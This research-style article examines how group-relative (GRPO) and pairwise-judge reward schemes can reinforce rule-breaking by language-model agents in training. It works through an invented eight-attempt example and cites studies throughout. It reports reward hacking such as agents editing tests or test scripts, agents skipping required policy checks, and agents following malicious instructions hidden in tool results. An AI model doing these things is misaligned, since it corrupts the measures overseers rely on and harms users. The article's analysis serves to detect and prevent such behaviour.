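# Constraint violations in pairwise and group-relative reward comparisons

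## What is compared, and how a comparison becomes a training signal

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It runs commands, reads files, edits code or searches the web, receives the results, and eventually stops and gives an answer. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. Pairwise and group-relative methods compare each attempt with others at the same task. In a pairwise method, a judge picks the better of two attempts, while in a group-relative method, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group.

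Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a bug without touching the tests. An attempt that edits the tests anyway can easily look better than one that leaves them alone but only partly fixes the bug, and a method that rewards attempts for being better than the rest may then reinforce the violation. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the violating attempt's score. Whether the penalty still discourages the violation after the comparison depends on the other attempts in the group and on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

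### One task, several attempts

The thing compared is the trajectory, meaning one complete attempt at a task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, write it as a sequence in which reasoning steps, tool calls and the environment's responses alternate until a final answer closes it. Many papers say "rollout" for the same thing. For each task the model produces a group of G trajectories. All of them start from the same instructions and the same files. They differ because the model draws each next word from a probability distribution, so one attempt may open the right file at once while another wanders off. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model seen as such a distribution over actions.)

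A scorer then gives each trajectory a reward. For coding tasks, the scorer can simply run the repository's tests. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a trajectory 1 if its final patch passes and 0 if it does not. Other scorers give partial credit.

To turn these rewards into changes in the model, the algorithm needs one more number per trajectory, the advantage (A). Training makes a trajectory more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The model learns only from its own attempts, not from examples of ideal ones, so a developer can teach it about a rule only through the advantages.

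### The group-relative advantage

The most common way to compute the advantage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The standard algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needed a second network of about the same size as the model to predict the expected reward. An attempt counted as good if its reward was higher than the prediction. Shao and colleagues removed the second network, sampled 64 answers to each question, and used the group's average reward in place of the prediction. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) traces the variants that followed through DeepSeek-R1, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) still describes GRPO as the dominant approach among methods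 without the second network.

For trajectory i in a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ)

Here rᵢ is the trajectory's own reward and mean(r) is the group's average reward, so the numerator is positive exactly when the trajectory did better than average. The denominator contains the standard deviation of the group's rewards, std(r), or "spread", which is roughly how far a typical reward lies from the mean. Dividing by it puts groups with tiny and large reward differences on the same scale. Later papers added δ, a very small positive constant, to the 2024 formula to prevent division by zero when all rewards are equal. Dr. GRPO, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a widely used variant, omits the division by the spread.

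If one of four attempts passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If three of the four pass, each pass gets about +0.58 and the single failure gets about −1.73. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives this pattern in general for pass-or-fail rewards and observes it during training, where the advantages of successes shrink as the model improves and those of the rare failures become more negative. If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

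Models write text one token, or word-piece, at a time. For each token, the update multiplies the advantage by a probability ratio, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. Clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1 + ε if the advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if the advantage is negative.

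When the reward arrives only at the end, Shao and colleagues give every token in the trajectory the same advantage. If an agent reads the bug report, finds the faulty function, breaks a rule by editing a test, and then writes a decent patch, the command that edited the test gets the same advantage as the patch. When that advantage is positive, training reinforces the violation along with the good work.

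### Judges that compare two attempts

Many tasks have no test suite, so a language model has to score the attempts. Zhang and colleagues study travel planning and research reports, and they find that scoring attempts one at a time works poorly as the agent improves. The scores fall in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When they scored one group of trajectories repeatedly, the noise in the judge's scores was about as large as the differences between the trajectories. GRPO amplifies this noise into large advantages because it divides by the spread of the group's scores, which is tiny.

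Their alternative is a pairwise judge, which sees two trajectories for the same task and decides which is better. The judge is a model here, but in other settings it can be a person. In *ArenaRL*, it receives the user's request, both trajectories and a rubric that covers the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer. It scores each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, because language models tend to favour the candidate in a particular position. Pairwise judging is also useful where tests exist. Wu and colleagues have the model being trained compare its own coding attempts, but only those with the same test result, and mark each preference as slight, clear or strong.

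A pile of verdicts is not yet a reward for each trajectory. A standard way to get from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every trajectory a hidden score s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

When two sides have equal scores, each wins half the time. A side whose score is 1 higher has a 73% chance of winning, and a side whose score is 2 higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. The usual reward model is based on the same formula. It is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores answers one at a time, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

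The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted verdicts. Fitting the model therefore requires a convention to fix the scores, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires them to sum to zero. This is harmless for ordinary quality judgements, but for rules it means that the scale has no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable. A low score records that a trajectory tends to lose to its rivals, and a trajectory that broke a rule can score high if its rivals are poor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a related limitation: the model compresses every dimension of quality into a single number, so safety and helpfulness have to trade off against each other.

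In GRPO, too, adding the same constant to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, because the group's mean reward changes by the same amount.

### Rules and prices

A preference is something a developer would give up for enough of something else. Developers prefer short patches to long ones, for example, but will take a long patch that fixes the bug over a short one that doesn't. A constraint here is a rule that a trajectory must follow no matter what it would gain by breaking it.

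Anthropic draws this distinction in its guidance for its model Claude. Claude is meant to weigh most potential harms against benefits, but a short list of hard constraints, such as never giving serious help to makers of mass-casualty weapons, is exempt from this weighing. These constraints act as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions". Anthropic acknowledges that treating a constraint as absolute will sometimes be a mistake, and accepts those few bad outcomes in exchange for reliability. "Do not edit the tests" is a much less serious rule, but there is a good case for treating it the same way, because the tests are used to measure whether an attempt succeeded. Once an attempt rewrites them, their results are no longer reliable evidence that might have justified breaking the rule.

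In training, the simplest way to express a rule is a deduction. Let q be the task score, meaning how well the trajectory did the task with the constraint left aside. Let v be 1 for a violator, a trajectory that broke the constraint, and 0 for a compliant one. With a fixed penalty p, the reward is

r = q − p·v

Subtracting a penalty p for a violation treats the constraint as a preference, because a violating attempt still ranks above a compliant one if its task score is more than p higher.

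Researchers have tried to get closer to a real constraint in several ways. One is to make the penalty for a violation very large. *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026), on robots that follow spoken or written directions, penalises a planned path for a collision, or for passing within 15 centimetres of an obstacle, by far more than any ordinary reward term could offset. The result is approximately a lexicographic preference, in which safety decides first and other qualities matter only between equally safe paths. The paper evaluates the reward as a whole, so it doesn't show how large the penalty needs to be. Another way is to remove the violation from the reward entirely, as *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) does for caregiver agents, so that an agent cannot make up for a safety failure by scoring well on later turns.

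Girgis and colleagues use "constraint" for a looser requirement. They set a target rate of violations, 1% in their test environment, and training raises or lowers the penalty until the model meets it. That is a sensible goal for many behaviours, but it applies to the average over many trajectories, so an attempt that violates the constraint need not lose to one that complies.

### Eight attempts under one rule

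Coding agents sometimes interfere with tests during training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team reviewed the training trajectories of one of its models and found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of them and with the scripts that run the tests in 8.25%. These attempts passed 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with 60% overall, in environments that the team had already hardened against known tricks. Looking up an existing solution was the violation that exceeded the overall pass rate, at 72%.

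However, the averages do not show what happens inside a single group. An agent may well tamper mostly on tasks where it is failing to make progress, and there a tampered pass is compared with honest failures. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a coding agent that must implement a function so that the tests pass, under instructions not to modify the test file. Some of the test files expect two different outputs for the same input, so no honest solution to those tasks can get full marks.

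Penalties can also work. When the Qwen Team added a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour during training, the share of attempts that passed with the help of a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on average across three benchmarks. The penalty applied to individual tokens, so it was more targeted than a single deduction from a trajectory's reward.

To illustrate the single deduction, we can use an invented group of eight attempts at one bug fix, under the rule "do not edit the tests". The task score is the share of tests that pass at the end. Three attempts edited the tests, so the violation share f, the fraction of attempts that broke the rule, is 3/8. The penalty p is 0.5.

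| Attempt | Edited the tests | Task score q | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | yes | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| V2 | yes | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| V3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| C1 | no | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C2 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C3 | no | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C5 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The penalty moves V1 and V2 from a tie with C1 for first place to below both C1 and C2. At 0.5, they still outrank C3, C4 and C5, which followed the rule but did less well at the task.

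A penalty that is too small is only part of the explanation, because the ranking alone does not determine the update. For a group like this, we need to ask which trajectories rank above which, which have a positive advantage, and how strongly the algorithm pushes each one.

Training can make an attempt more likely even when another attempt in its group ranks higher. In a group with rewards 1.0, 0.9, 0 and 0, the attempt with 0.9 ranks below the best one but is well above the mean of 0.475, so training makes it more likely. The strength of the signal can also vary for the same attempt. In the pass-or-fail example above, the same passing attempt received +1.73 or +0.58, depending only on how many of the others passed.

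The table shows only V1's rank. Whether training makes its test-editing more likely depends on whether 0.5 is above or below the group's mean, which the penalties on V1, V2 and V3 have also lowered.

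## How a pairwise judge comes to prefer the trajectory that broke the rule

In the invented group of eight, every attempt that edited the tests lost 0.5, because the example assumed the developer knew which ones had. A pairwise judge doesn't subtract a fixed penalty. Suppose it compares V1, which edited the tests and passes all of them, with C2, which left them alone and passes 60%. V1 loses only if the judge notices the edit and considers it worse than failing 40% of the tests. If the judge compares V1 with V2, which also edited the tests, one of them has to win unless the judge can call a tie or reject both.

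### Violations the judge never sees

Suppose a customer-service agent must check that an order is eligible before refunding it. One attempt skips the check, but the order happens to be eligible, so the refund is correct and the customer gets a reply identical to the one from an attempt that did the check. A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot tell which attempt broke the rule.

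*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how such a judge behaves. In a simulated support desk, a scripted agent always followed the procedure, and a program then put a single fault into each of its correct runs. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Four kinds, including the skipped check, leave the reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was given the full record and told to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the correct runs.

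Mohammadi's judges assessed one trajectory at a time. A pairwise judge with the same restricted view would still name a winner, but it would have to choose based on tone, length or the order of presentation. It could even do worse than guessing. If skipping the check lets the agent grant a refund that the rules forbid, the judge may prefer that agent's reply because it gives the customer what they wanted.

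Some judges see only part of the process. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues list the reasoning, the tool calls and the final answer in the judge's input, but not the tool results. Some violations show only in those results. For example, a command that overwrites a file looks routine unless the judge can read the earlier output that marked the file as protected.

Showing the judge everything can make the input too long to judge reliably. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories in which one is known to be better. Accuracy was fairly stable on inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Accuracy fell more steeply for language models that compared two trajectories in one prompt than for reward models that read one trajectory at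 a time, probably because two trajectories double the text. Cutting or summarising the trajectories shortens the prompt but may remove the one command that broke the rule.

The agent's own account is less reliable than the record. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes trajectories that end with a polished confirmation even though the booking failed, and a judge that rewards the narration passes them. To fix this, the paper proposes tuning the judge's instructions against the true outcomes of a small set of trajectories. That should help with failed bookings, but not with the skipped eligibility check, because the outcome there is correct.

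### Violations that count for too little

A judge may see the whole record and still give the violation little weight. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a customer database and then, halfway through, tells it to work only on the test copy. One attempt carries on with the original plan and finishes the job, while another switches to the copy and finishes only part of it. Wang and colleagues found that weaker judges often favour the first kind of attempt, crediting the completed tool calls even though the user had changed the instructions. They also found that judges often overlook a safety violation at the end of a long trajectory when the earlier turns were helpful and harmless. Both findings come from reading the judges' mistakes, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is.

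The benchmark measures accuracy on 51 pairs about refusing harmful requests. In a typical pair, one trajectory refuses properly, while the other either complies or refuses only after making progress towards the harm. Some pairs test the opposite mistake, refusing a harmless request. Two people independently picked the better trajectory in each pair and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The pairwise judges saw every pair in both orders. The table shows five of the 21 evaluators that Wang and colleagues tested.

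| Evaluator | Safety refusals | Hard multi-turn planning | Average over all seven parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.8% | 45.8% | 68.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 78.6% | 48.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.9% | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 40.7% | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scores one trajectory at a time) | 58.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

With only 51 pairs, a score between roughly 40% and 60% is hard to tell from guessing. All six reward models that score one trajectory at a time fall in that range, and so does Qwen-Plus, which has the best average. A developer who chose a judge by its average could therefore end up with one that barely distinguishes a proper refusal from unsafe compliance. GPT-5 is clearly better than chance on safety but not on hard planning tasks.

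Judges also excuse violations that they have noticed. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding trajectories, 268 of which contain cheating, such as modifying tests or writing code that targets specific test cases. They read through the cases that models had missed and found that models sometimes cleared a trajectory because the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it was doing, though neither makes the cheating acceptable if the rule is a constraint.

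Judges of ordinary code have a related weakness. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), they give too much credit for idiomatic names, clean structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects that can be found only by working out what the code will do. In one example, the judge gave a piece of code 4 out of 5 and a human reviewer gave it 2.

### When breaking the rule produces the better result

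An airline customer asks to change a ticket, but the fare rules forbid it. One agent changes the ticket anyway, and the other explains why it can't. If the developer asks a judge which agent served the customer better, the judge can pick the one that broke the rule and still be answering the question correctly.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often apparent successes hide something like this. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. A program scores each attempt, mainly by checking whether the database ends up in the right state. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempted each task four times. GPT-5 then read the policy and the full transcripts and answered separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent's actions complied with the policy and whether its statements matched the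 data it had retrieved. The share of reported successes that failed at least one of these checks ranged from 27% to 78%.

Some of those failures are not broken constraints as defined here, because the checks also cover misreported facts and unanswered questions. A model supplied the labels, although the researchers examined 131 cases by hand. Even so, a judge that rewards task completion would count all these runs as successes.

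### Two violators, one winner

Suppose the tests for a bug fix contradict each other, so no honest attempt can pass them all, and every attempt in the group tampers with them. One attempt changes a single expected value, and another deletes the test file. A judge that must pick a winner will sensibly pick the first, but its verdict looks the same as a win over an honest attempt.

Judges pick winners even when they have little basis for doing so. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored answers one at a time on a ten-point scale. The average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. When asked to choose between the same answers, both models still picked winners, and on many questions the winner changed when the comparison was repeated.

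Allowing ties helps less than one might expect. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave judges pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well and told them to consider only how well the answers followed those instructions. The judges could answer "tie", but did so for only 2.4% to 7.3% of the pairs, depending on the model. When the same models scored the answers separately, the two scores were identical for 85% to 93% of the pairs.

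### Comparing against scoring one at a time

There is a good case for pairwise judging when candidates are close. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that separate scores bunch together for chat answers, as they did for Zhang and colleagues' agents. When GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs both ways, separate scores tied on 59.8% of them and direct comparison on 3.9%. Separate scores captured 21.1% of the possible benefit and direct comparison captured 61.2%, where 0% is choosing at random and 100% is always choosing the better answer. Where separate scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the pairwise judge nearly always named a winner, and was right 78.5% of the time.

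So the extra verdicts were informative. However, the reference labels in that experiment record the general quality of chat answers, and 500 easy pairs, each with a deliberately unhelpful answer, raise the overall figure. The experiment doesn't show whether direct comparison makes a judge more likely to reject an answer that broke a rule.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, come closer to that question. They used GRPO with groups of four trajectories to train agents on tasks that included harmful requests and hidden malicious instructions. Their judge compared every pair in a group, and they told it in its prompt that the agent must refuse a harmful task straight away and must not refuse a harmless one. They also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a judge that read one trajectory at a time under the same rule and labelled it appropriate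 or inappropriate. The agent trained on comparisons refused 87% of harmful tasks, against 79% for the agent trained on single-trajectory labels. It also followed malicious instructions less often, 42% of the time against 51% when they were in the user's prompt, and 33% against 44% when they were hidden in tool results.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gain to timing. A comparison can favour an agent that refuses at once over one that follows a malicious instruction for several steps and then stops, whereas a single score tends to treat the two alike. That is plausible, but comparisons also allowed finer distinctions within a group. The judge of single trajectories had only two labels, so all four trajectories in a group could easily get the same one, in which case the judge provided no signal. A five- or ten-point safety score might have produced some of the same gain.

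The TRACE results give a more direct reason to think that comparison helps. Models were scored on detecting cheating in coding trajectories, using macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts cheating and honest trajectories equally. When models saw one trajectory at a time, the best score was 45%, from GPT-5.2. When they saw larger sets, the best score rose to 63%. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, improving by 34 points when it saw ten trajectories at a time. On single trajectories, it had raised no false alarms but missed most of the cheating. However, the models were asked to identify which trajectories cheated, which is a different task from judging which trajectory is better.

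Pairwise comparison can also make a judge easier to sway with style. In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues had a model rewrite the losing answer from a pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts, but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. They also compared answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions with an answer that followed them all. Before rewriting, both methods usually ranked the compliant answer higher. When the non-compliant answer was made more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially for answers that broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed.

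This last result is the closest to a rule violation, because the judges were told to assess only the instructions. The judges were open models from 2024 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the task was formatting chat answers, so stronger judges may do better on agent trajectories. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarizes earlier work that fits this pattern. Pairwise verdicts agree with human verdicts more than separate scores do, because each answer gives the judge a reference point for the other, but they are also more sensitive to length and tone. Judges that score answers separately are easier to fool with text written to attack them.

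The advantage of pairwise judging therefore seems to extend to rule violations when the judge is looking for them, and comparison may help it spot the trajectory that did something unusual. When the judge is asked which trajectory is better overall, comparison can just as easily magnify a difference in style. The benefit also depends on the group. When Deshpande and colleagues raised the share of cheating trajectories in the sets from 10% to 75%, models became worse at identifying the type of cheating. Comparison is therefore likely to help a judge least in groups where most attempts broke the rule, which are also the groups where the judge most often has to choose between two violators.

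### Putting the rule into the judge's question

The simplest remedy is to ask the judge about the constraint before asking about quality. *LCO* (2026) compares two agent trajectories with a prompt that puts safety first and task completion second. The prompt allows an agent to skip the unsafe parts of a task if it tells the user and does the rest correctly. A cautious attempt that finished less of the work should therefore beat an unsafe one that finished everything.

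Mohammadi's data show how much the judge's instructions matter. For faults that left the reply unchanged, the 14-billion-parameter judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply. It flagged faulty runs at a rate 69 percentage points higher than matching correct runs. Telling it to check each step raised the difference to 100 points, the maximum, but did little to help it catch faults in the reply itself. When a fault added an invented promise to the reply, in one of four wordings, the judge caught one wording every time and the other three in only one of 42 cases. An 8-billion-parameter judge with the same instructions flagged every correct run as faulty, so the remedy also depends on a capable model. Neither this experiment nor the one by Agarwal and colleagues tests whether asking about the rule first works better than asking about it last.

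The wording of the rule can also change the verdict. In one example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an agent republished copyrighted health information. A DeepSeek model judged the trajectory safe in all three runs under the original policy, and judged it safe again when the policy was rewritten in the passive voice. But it judged the trajectory unsafe under another rewording with the same meaning. During training, an effect like this could determine which behaviour the agent learns.

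Putting every rule into the question also has a drawback. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) quotes a judge that rejected conversations from τ-bench in which the agent had done what the customer asked. It rejected two of them because the agent sent the customer a message and called a tool in the same turn, which the policy prohibits. By Cao and colleagues' standard, the judge was right and the benchmark was too lenient. But few developers would want an agent to lose to a less capable one over such a minor violation. The prompt has to state which rules are constraints and let the judge weigh the rest with other qualities.

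A second remedy is to collect separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Safe RLHF, a 2023 training method, did this for chat models. Annotators compared two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set of comparisons. The annotators also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, which gave the harm scale a zero point that comparisons alone do not provide.

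Recent judges of agents divide the question in similar ways. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) prompts its judge to check first whether the agent stayed within what the user had authorised, and then whether it did anything unsafe, even at the user's request. Taking precautions after an unsafe action doesn't cancel it. The judge still has to combine the two answers into one score, so a strong result on one could hide a weak result on the other. Cao and colleagues keep the labels separate, and failing any one of six of them disqualifies a run. This changed the ranking of the three models and cut the share of tasks that a model completed in all four attempts from as high as 58% to between 2% and 24%.

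Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested a separate label during training, though on counselling replies and short stories rather than agents. Their main reward came from a model fitted to people's pairwise preferences. Every five steps, another language model looked for habits that this reward seemed to encourage and described them in a list. A judge then checked every response against the list and subtracted 0.5 from its reward for each habit it found. In counselling, replies averaged more than four of the listed habits after training without these checks, and fewer than two after training with them. The model trained with the checks also scored higher on an outside benchmark, 3.80 against 3.37. The result shows that a judge with a specific question can catch behaviour that a model of overall preference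 rewards. It doesn't show that the method would stop serious violations, because most of these habits, such as opening with "Okay", are harmless in a single reply.

The remaining remedy is to let the judge answer that both trajectories fail. An ordinary tie is not enough. In the scheme of Agarwal and colleagues, each side of a tie gets half a point, so two agents that both carried out a harmful task score the same as two that both refused. Tripathi and colleagues and Landesberg measured low tie rates, and a judge that avoids ties may also avoid rejecting both trajectories. But rejecting both only requires finding a violation in each, whereas declaring a tie requires judging them equally good.

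In practice, "both fail" amounts to a yes-or-no label for each trajectory. A developer could show the judge two trajectories together, ask whether each one broke the rule, and ask which is better only if neither did. The judge could still compare the two, but a trajectory that broke the rule could not pass merely because the other was worse. The developer would still have to decide what reward to give when both fail, and whether a separate check can overrule the judge.

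## From pairwise verdicts to group rewards

A judge compares trajectories in pairs, but GRPO needs one reward for each trajectory. A developer can compute these rewards by counting wins over all possible pairs, or by running a knockout tournament that skips most of them. The choice affects how much one mistaken verdict distorts the rewards, and whether the size of a penalty matters.

In the invented group of eight, suppose the judge accounts for the ban on editing the tests, so its correct order is C1, C2, C3, C4, C5, V1, V2, V3, with ties going to the lower number. Now suppose it makes one mistake and prefers a violating attempt to a compliant one.

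### Four ways to count verdicts

In a round robin, the judge compares every trajectory with every other, and each trajectory's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons it wins. A group of G trajectories needs G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for a group of eight. If the judge makes no mistakes, C1 has seven wins, V1 has two and V3 has none. If the judge wrongly prefers V1 to C1, V1 rises to three wins and ties with C5 for fifth place, while C1 drops to six and ties with C2 for first. V1's win rate rises from 0.29 to 0.43. This is still below the group mean, which is always 0.5 because each comparison produces one win and one loss. Training would reinforce V1 only if it got a second undeserved win.

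Comparing the other trajectories with a single anchor trajectory requires fewer comparisons, only seven for a group of eight. The judge scores each one against the anchor, and those scores determine the ranking. But each score then depends on one comparison. If the judge gives the passing tests so much weight that it scores V1 above C1, V1 moves from sixth place to first.

*ArenaRL* uses the attempt that the model produces when it always picks the most probable next token as the anchor. If the model often edits tests, this attempt will probably edit them too. In that case, beating the anchor shows only that a trajectory is better than one that edited the tests.

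Seeded single elimination, the format that Zhang and colleagues prefer, uses the anchor comparisons only to seed a knockout tournament. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on. Trajectories are ranked by the round in which they lose, and accumulated scores break ties. Seeding takes G − 1 comparisons and the knockout another G − 1, so a group of eight needs 14.

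With correct seeds, V1 meets C3 in the first round. If the judge wrongly lets V1 win, V1 then loses to C1 and finishes third or fourth. Its advantage is still positive, because one win puts a trajectory in the top half of the group, where every advantage is positive. The worst single mistake would be to let V3 beat C1. V3 would rise from last place to third or fourth, and C1 would fall from first to fifth at best. Training would then reinforce the worst violator and discourage the best honest attempt.

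A seeding mistake can have a similar effect even if the judge gets every match right. Suppose the mistake makes V1 the top seed. V1 then faces V3, another violator, in its first match and rightly wins. It loses the next match to C2, but by then it is already in the top half.

The fourth method fits Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts. It can use any set of comparisons that links all the trajectories, which takes from seven to 28 comparisons in a group of eight. If every pair is compared once, the fitted scores depend only on each trajectory's number of wins, so the wrong verdict for V1 over C1 again leaves V1 tied with C5. With fewer comparisons, the strength of the opponents matters more, and one undeserved win over C1 can raise V1's score a lot.

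A trajectory that loses every comparison would get a Bradley-Terry score of minus infinity, so the developer has to add a prior, an assumption that keeps the scores close together. In our example, V2 and V3 still lose to all six trajectories above them. If the prior is weak, their scores fall so low that they pull the group's mean below V1's score, and V1 gets a positive advantage even though it won only three of its seven comparisons. Ranking the trajectories by their fitted scores avoids this.

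| Method | Comparisons for eight | V1's place after one wrong verdict (otherwise sixth) | V1's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin win rate | 28 | tied for fifth | negative |
| Anchor | 7 | as high as first | positive if in the top four |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | third or fourth | positive |
| Bradley-Terry, all pairs | 28 | tied for fifth | negative unless the prior is weak |

Methods that use fewer comparisons therefore carry more risk here, because each verdict has more influence on the result. That is reasonable when mistakes are rare and random, but a judge that regularly favors responses for passing tests will make the same mistake in group after group.

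### What a rank leaves out

*ArenaRL* converts the final order into rewards with the formula

r = 1 − rank / (G − 1)

where the best trajectory has rank 0 and the worst has rank G − 1. In a group of eight, first place earns 1, second place earns 0.86, and last place earns 0. Once GRPO has subtracted the mean and divided by the spread, the top four places have advantages of +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22, and the bottom four have the same numbers in reverse order with a minus sign.

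Every group of eight gets these same numbers, whatever its trajectories did. Suppose the last-placed attempt in one group deleted a customer's database, while in another group all eight attempts followed the rules and the last one chose a clumsy variable name. Both earn 0 and an advantage of −1.53. If all eight attempts in a group broke the rule, the best still gets +1.53, as much as a flawless honest attempt would.

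A penalty can't fix this if the developer subtracts it and then ranks the trajectories, because the ranking changes only when the penalty moves a violator past another trajectory. In the group of eight, any penalty between 0 and 0.3 produces the same order, with C1 first and the three violators directly behind it. Any penalty above 0.8 puts all three violators at the bottom, and raising it from 0.81 to 1,000 changes nothing.

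Fitted Bradley-Terry scores keep slightly more information. If the judge compares each pair many times, a trajectory that loses 99% of its comparisons scores lower than one that loses 60%. But the score measures how reliably a trajectory loses, not how bad it is, so a trajectory with an obvious but trivial flaw can lose as reliably as one with a grave violation.

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) make a reasonable case for ignoring the size of score differences. They point out that reward models learn from pairwise choices, and so judge which answer is better more reliably than how much better it is. Their method ranks the reward model's scores and assigns evenly spaced advantages, from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. They compared it with GRPO on summarisation, chat and instruction following, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On summarisation and chat,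 GPT-5 usually preferred the rank-trained model's answers, though rarely by more than 60 to 40. The rank-based method also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the training steps.

Some of that speed may come from larger updates. With groups of eight, the average squared advantage under GOPO is about 1.7 times that under GRPO, and Choi and colleagues note that their models move away from the starting model faster. Their argument concerns reward sizes that a reward model estimated badly, but when a developer has deliberately chosen the size of a penalty, ranking discards that information too.

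### Tournaments in training

Zhang and colleagues turned to tournaments because separate scores were too bunched and noisy. They tried five formats on Open-Travel, a set of trip-planning tasks they built. Besides the formats described above, these included a Swiss system, which pairs trajectories with equal records for a few rounds, and double elimination, which removes a trajectory after its second loss. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each format in groups of eight. Two other models then compared the trained agents' work with fixed reference solutions.

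| Format | Comparisons for eight | Trained agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded format is nearly as accurate as the round robin with half the computation. However, these figures measure the trained agents' performance, not how often the two formats rank the same trajectories in the same order. The averages are close, but the gaps on individual tasks are larger. On route planning, the round robin led 23.3% to 16.9%, while on searches for nearby places the seeded format led 69.9% to 66.3%.

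With groups of 16, ArenaRL's seeded tournament reached 41.8%. GRPO with separate scores stayed at 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. But GRPO's judge received only the final answers, while ArenaRL's also received the reasoning and tool calls, so the tournament alone doesn't explain the gap.

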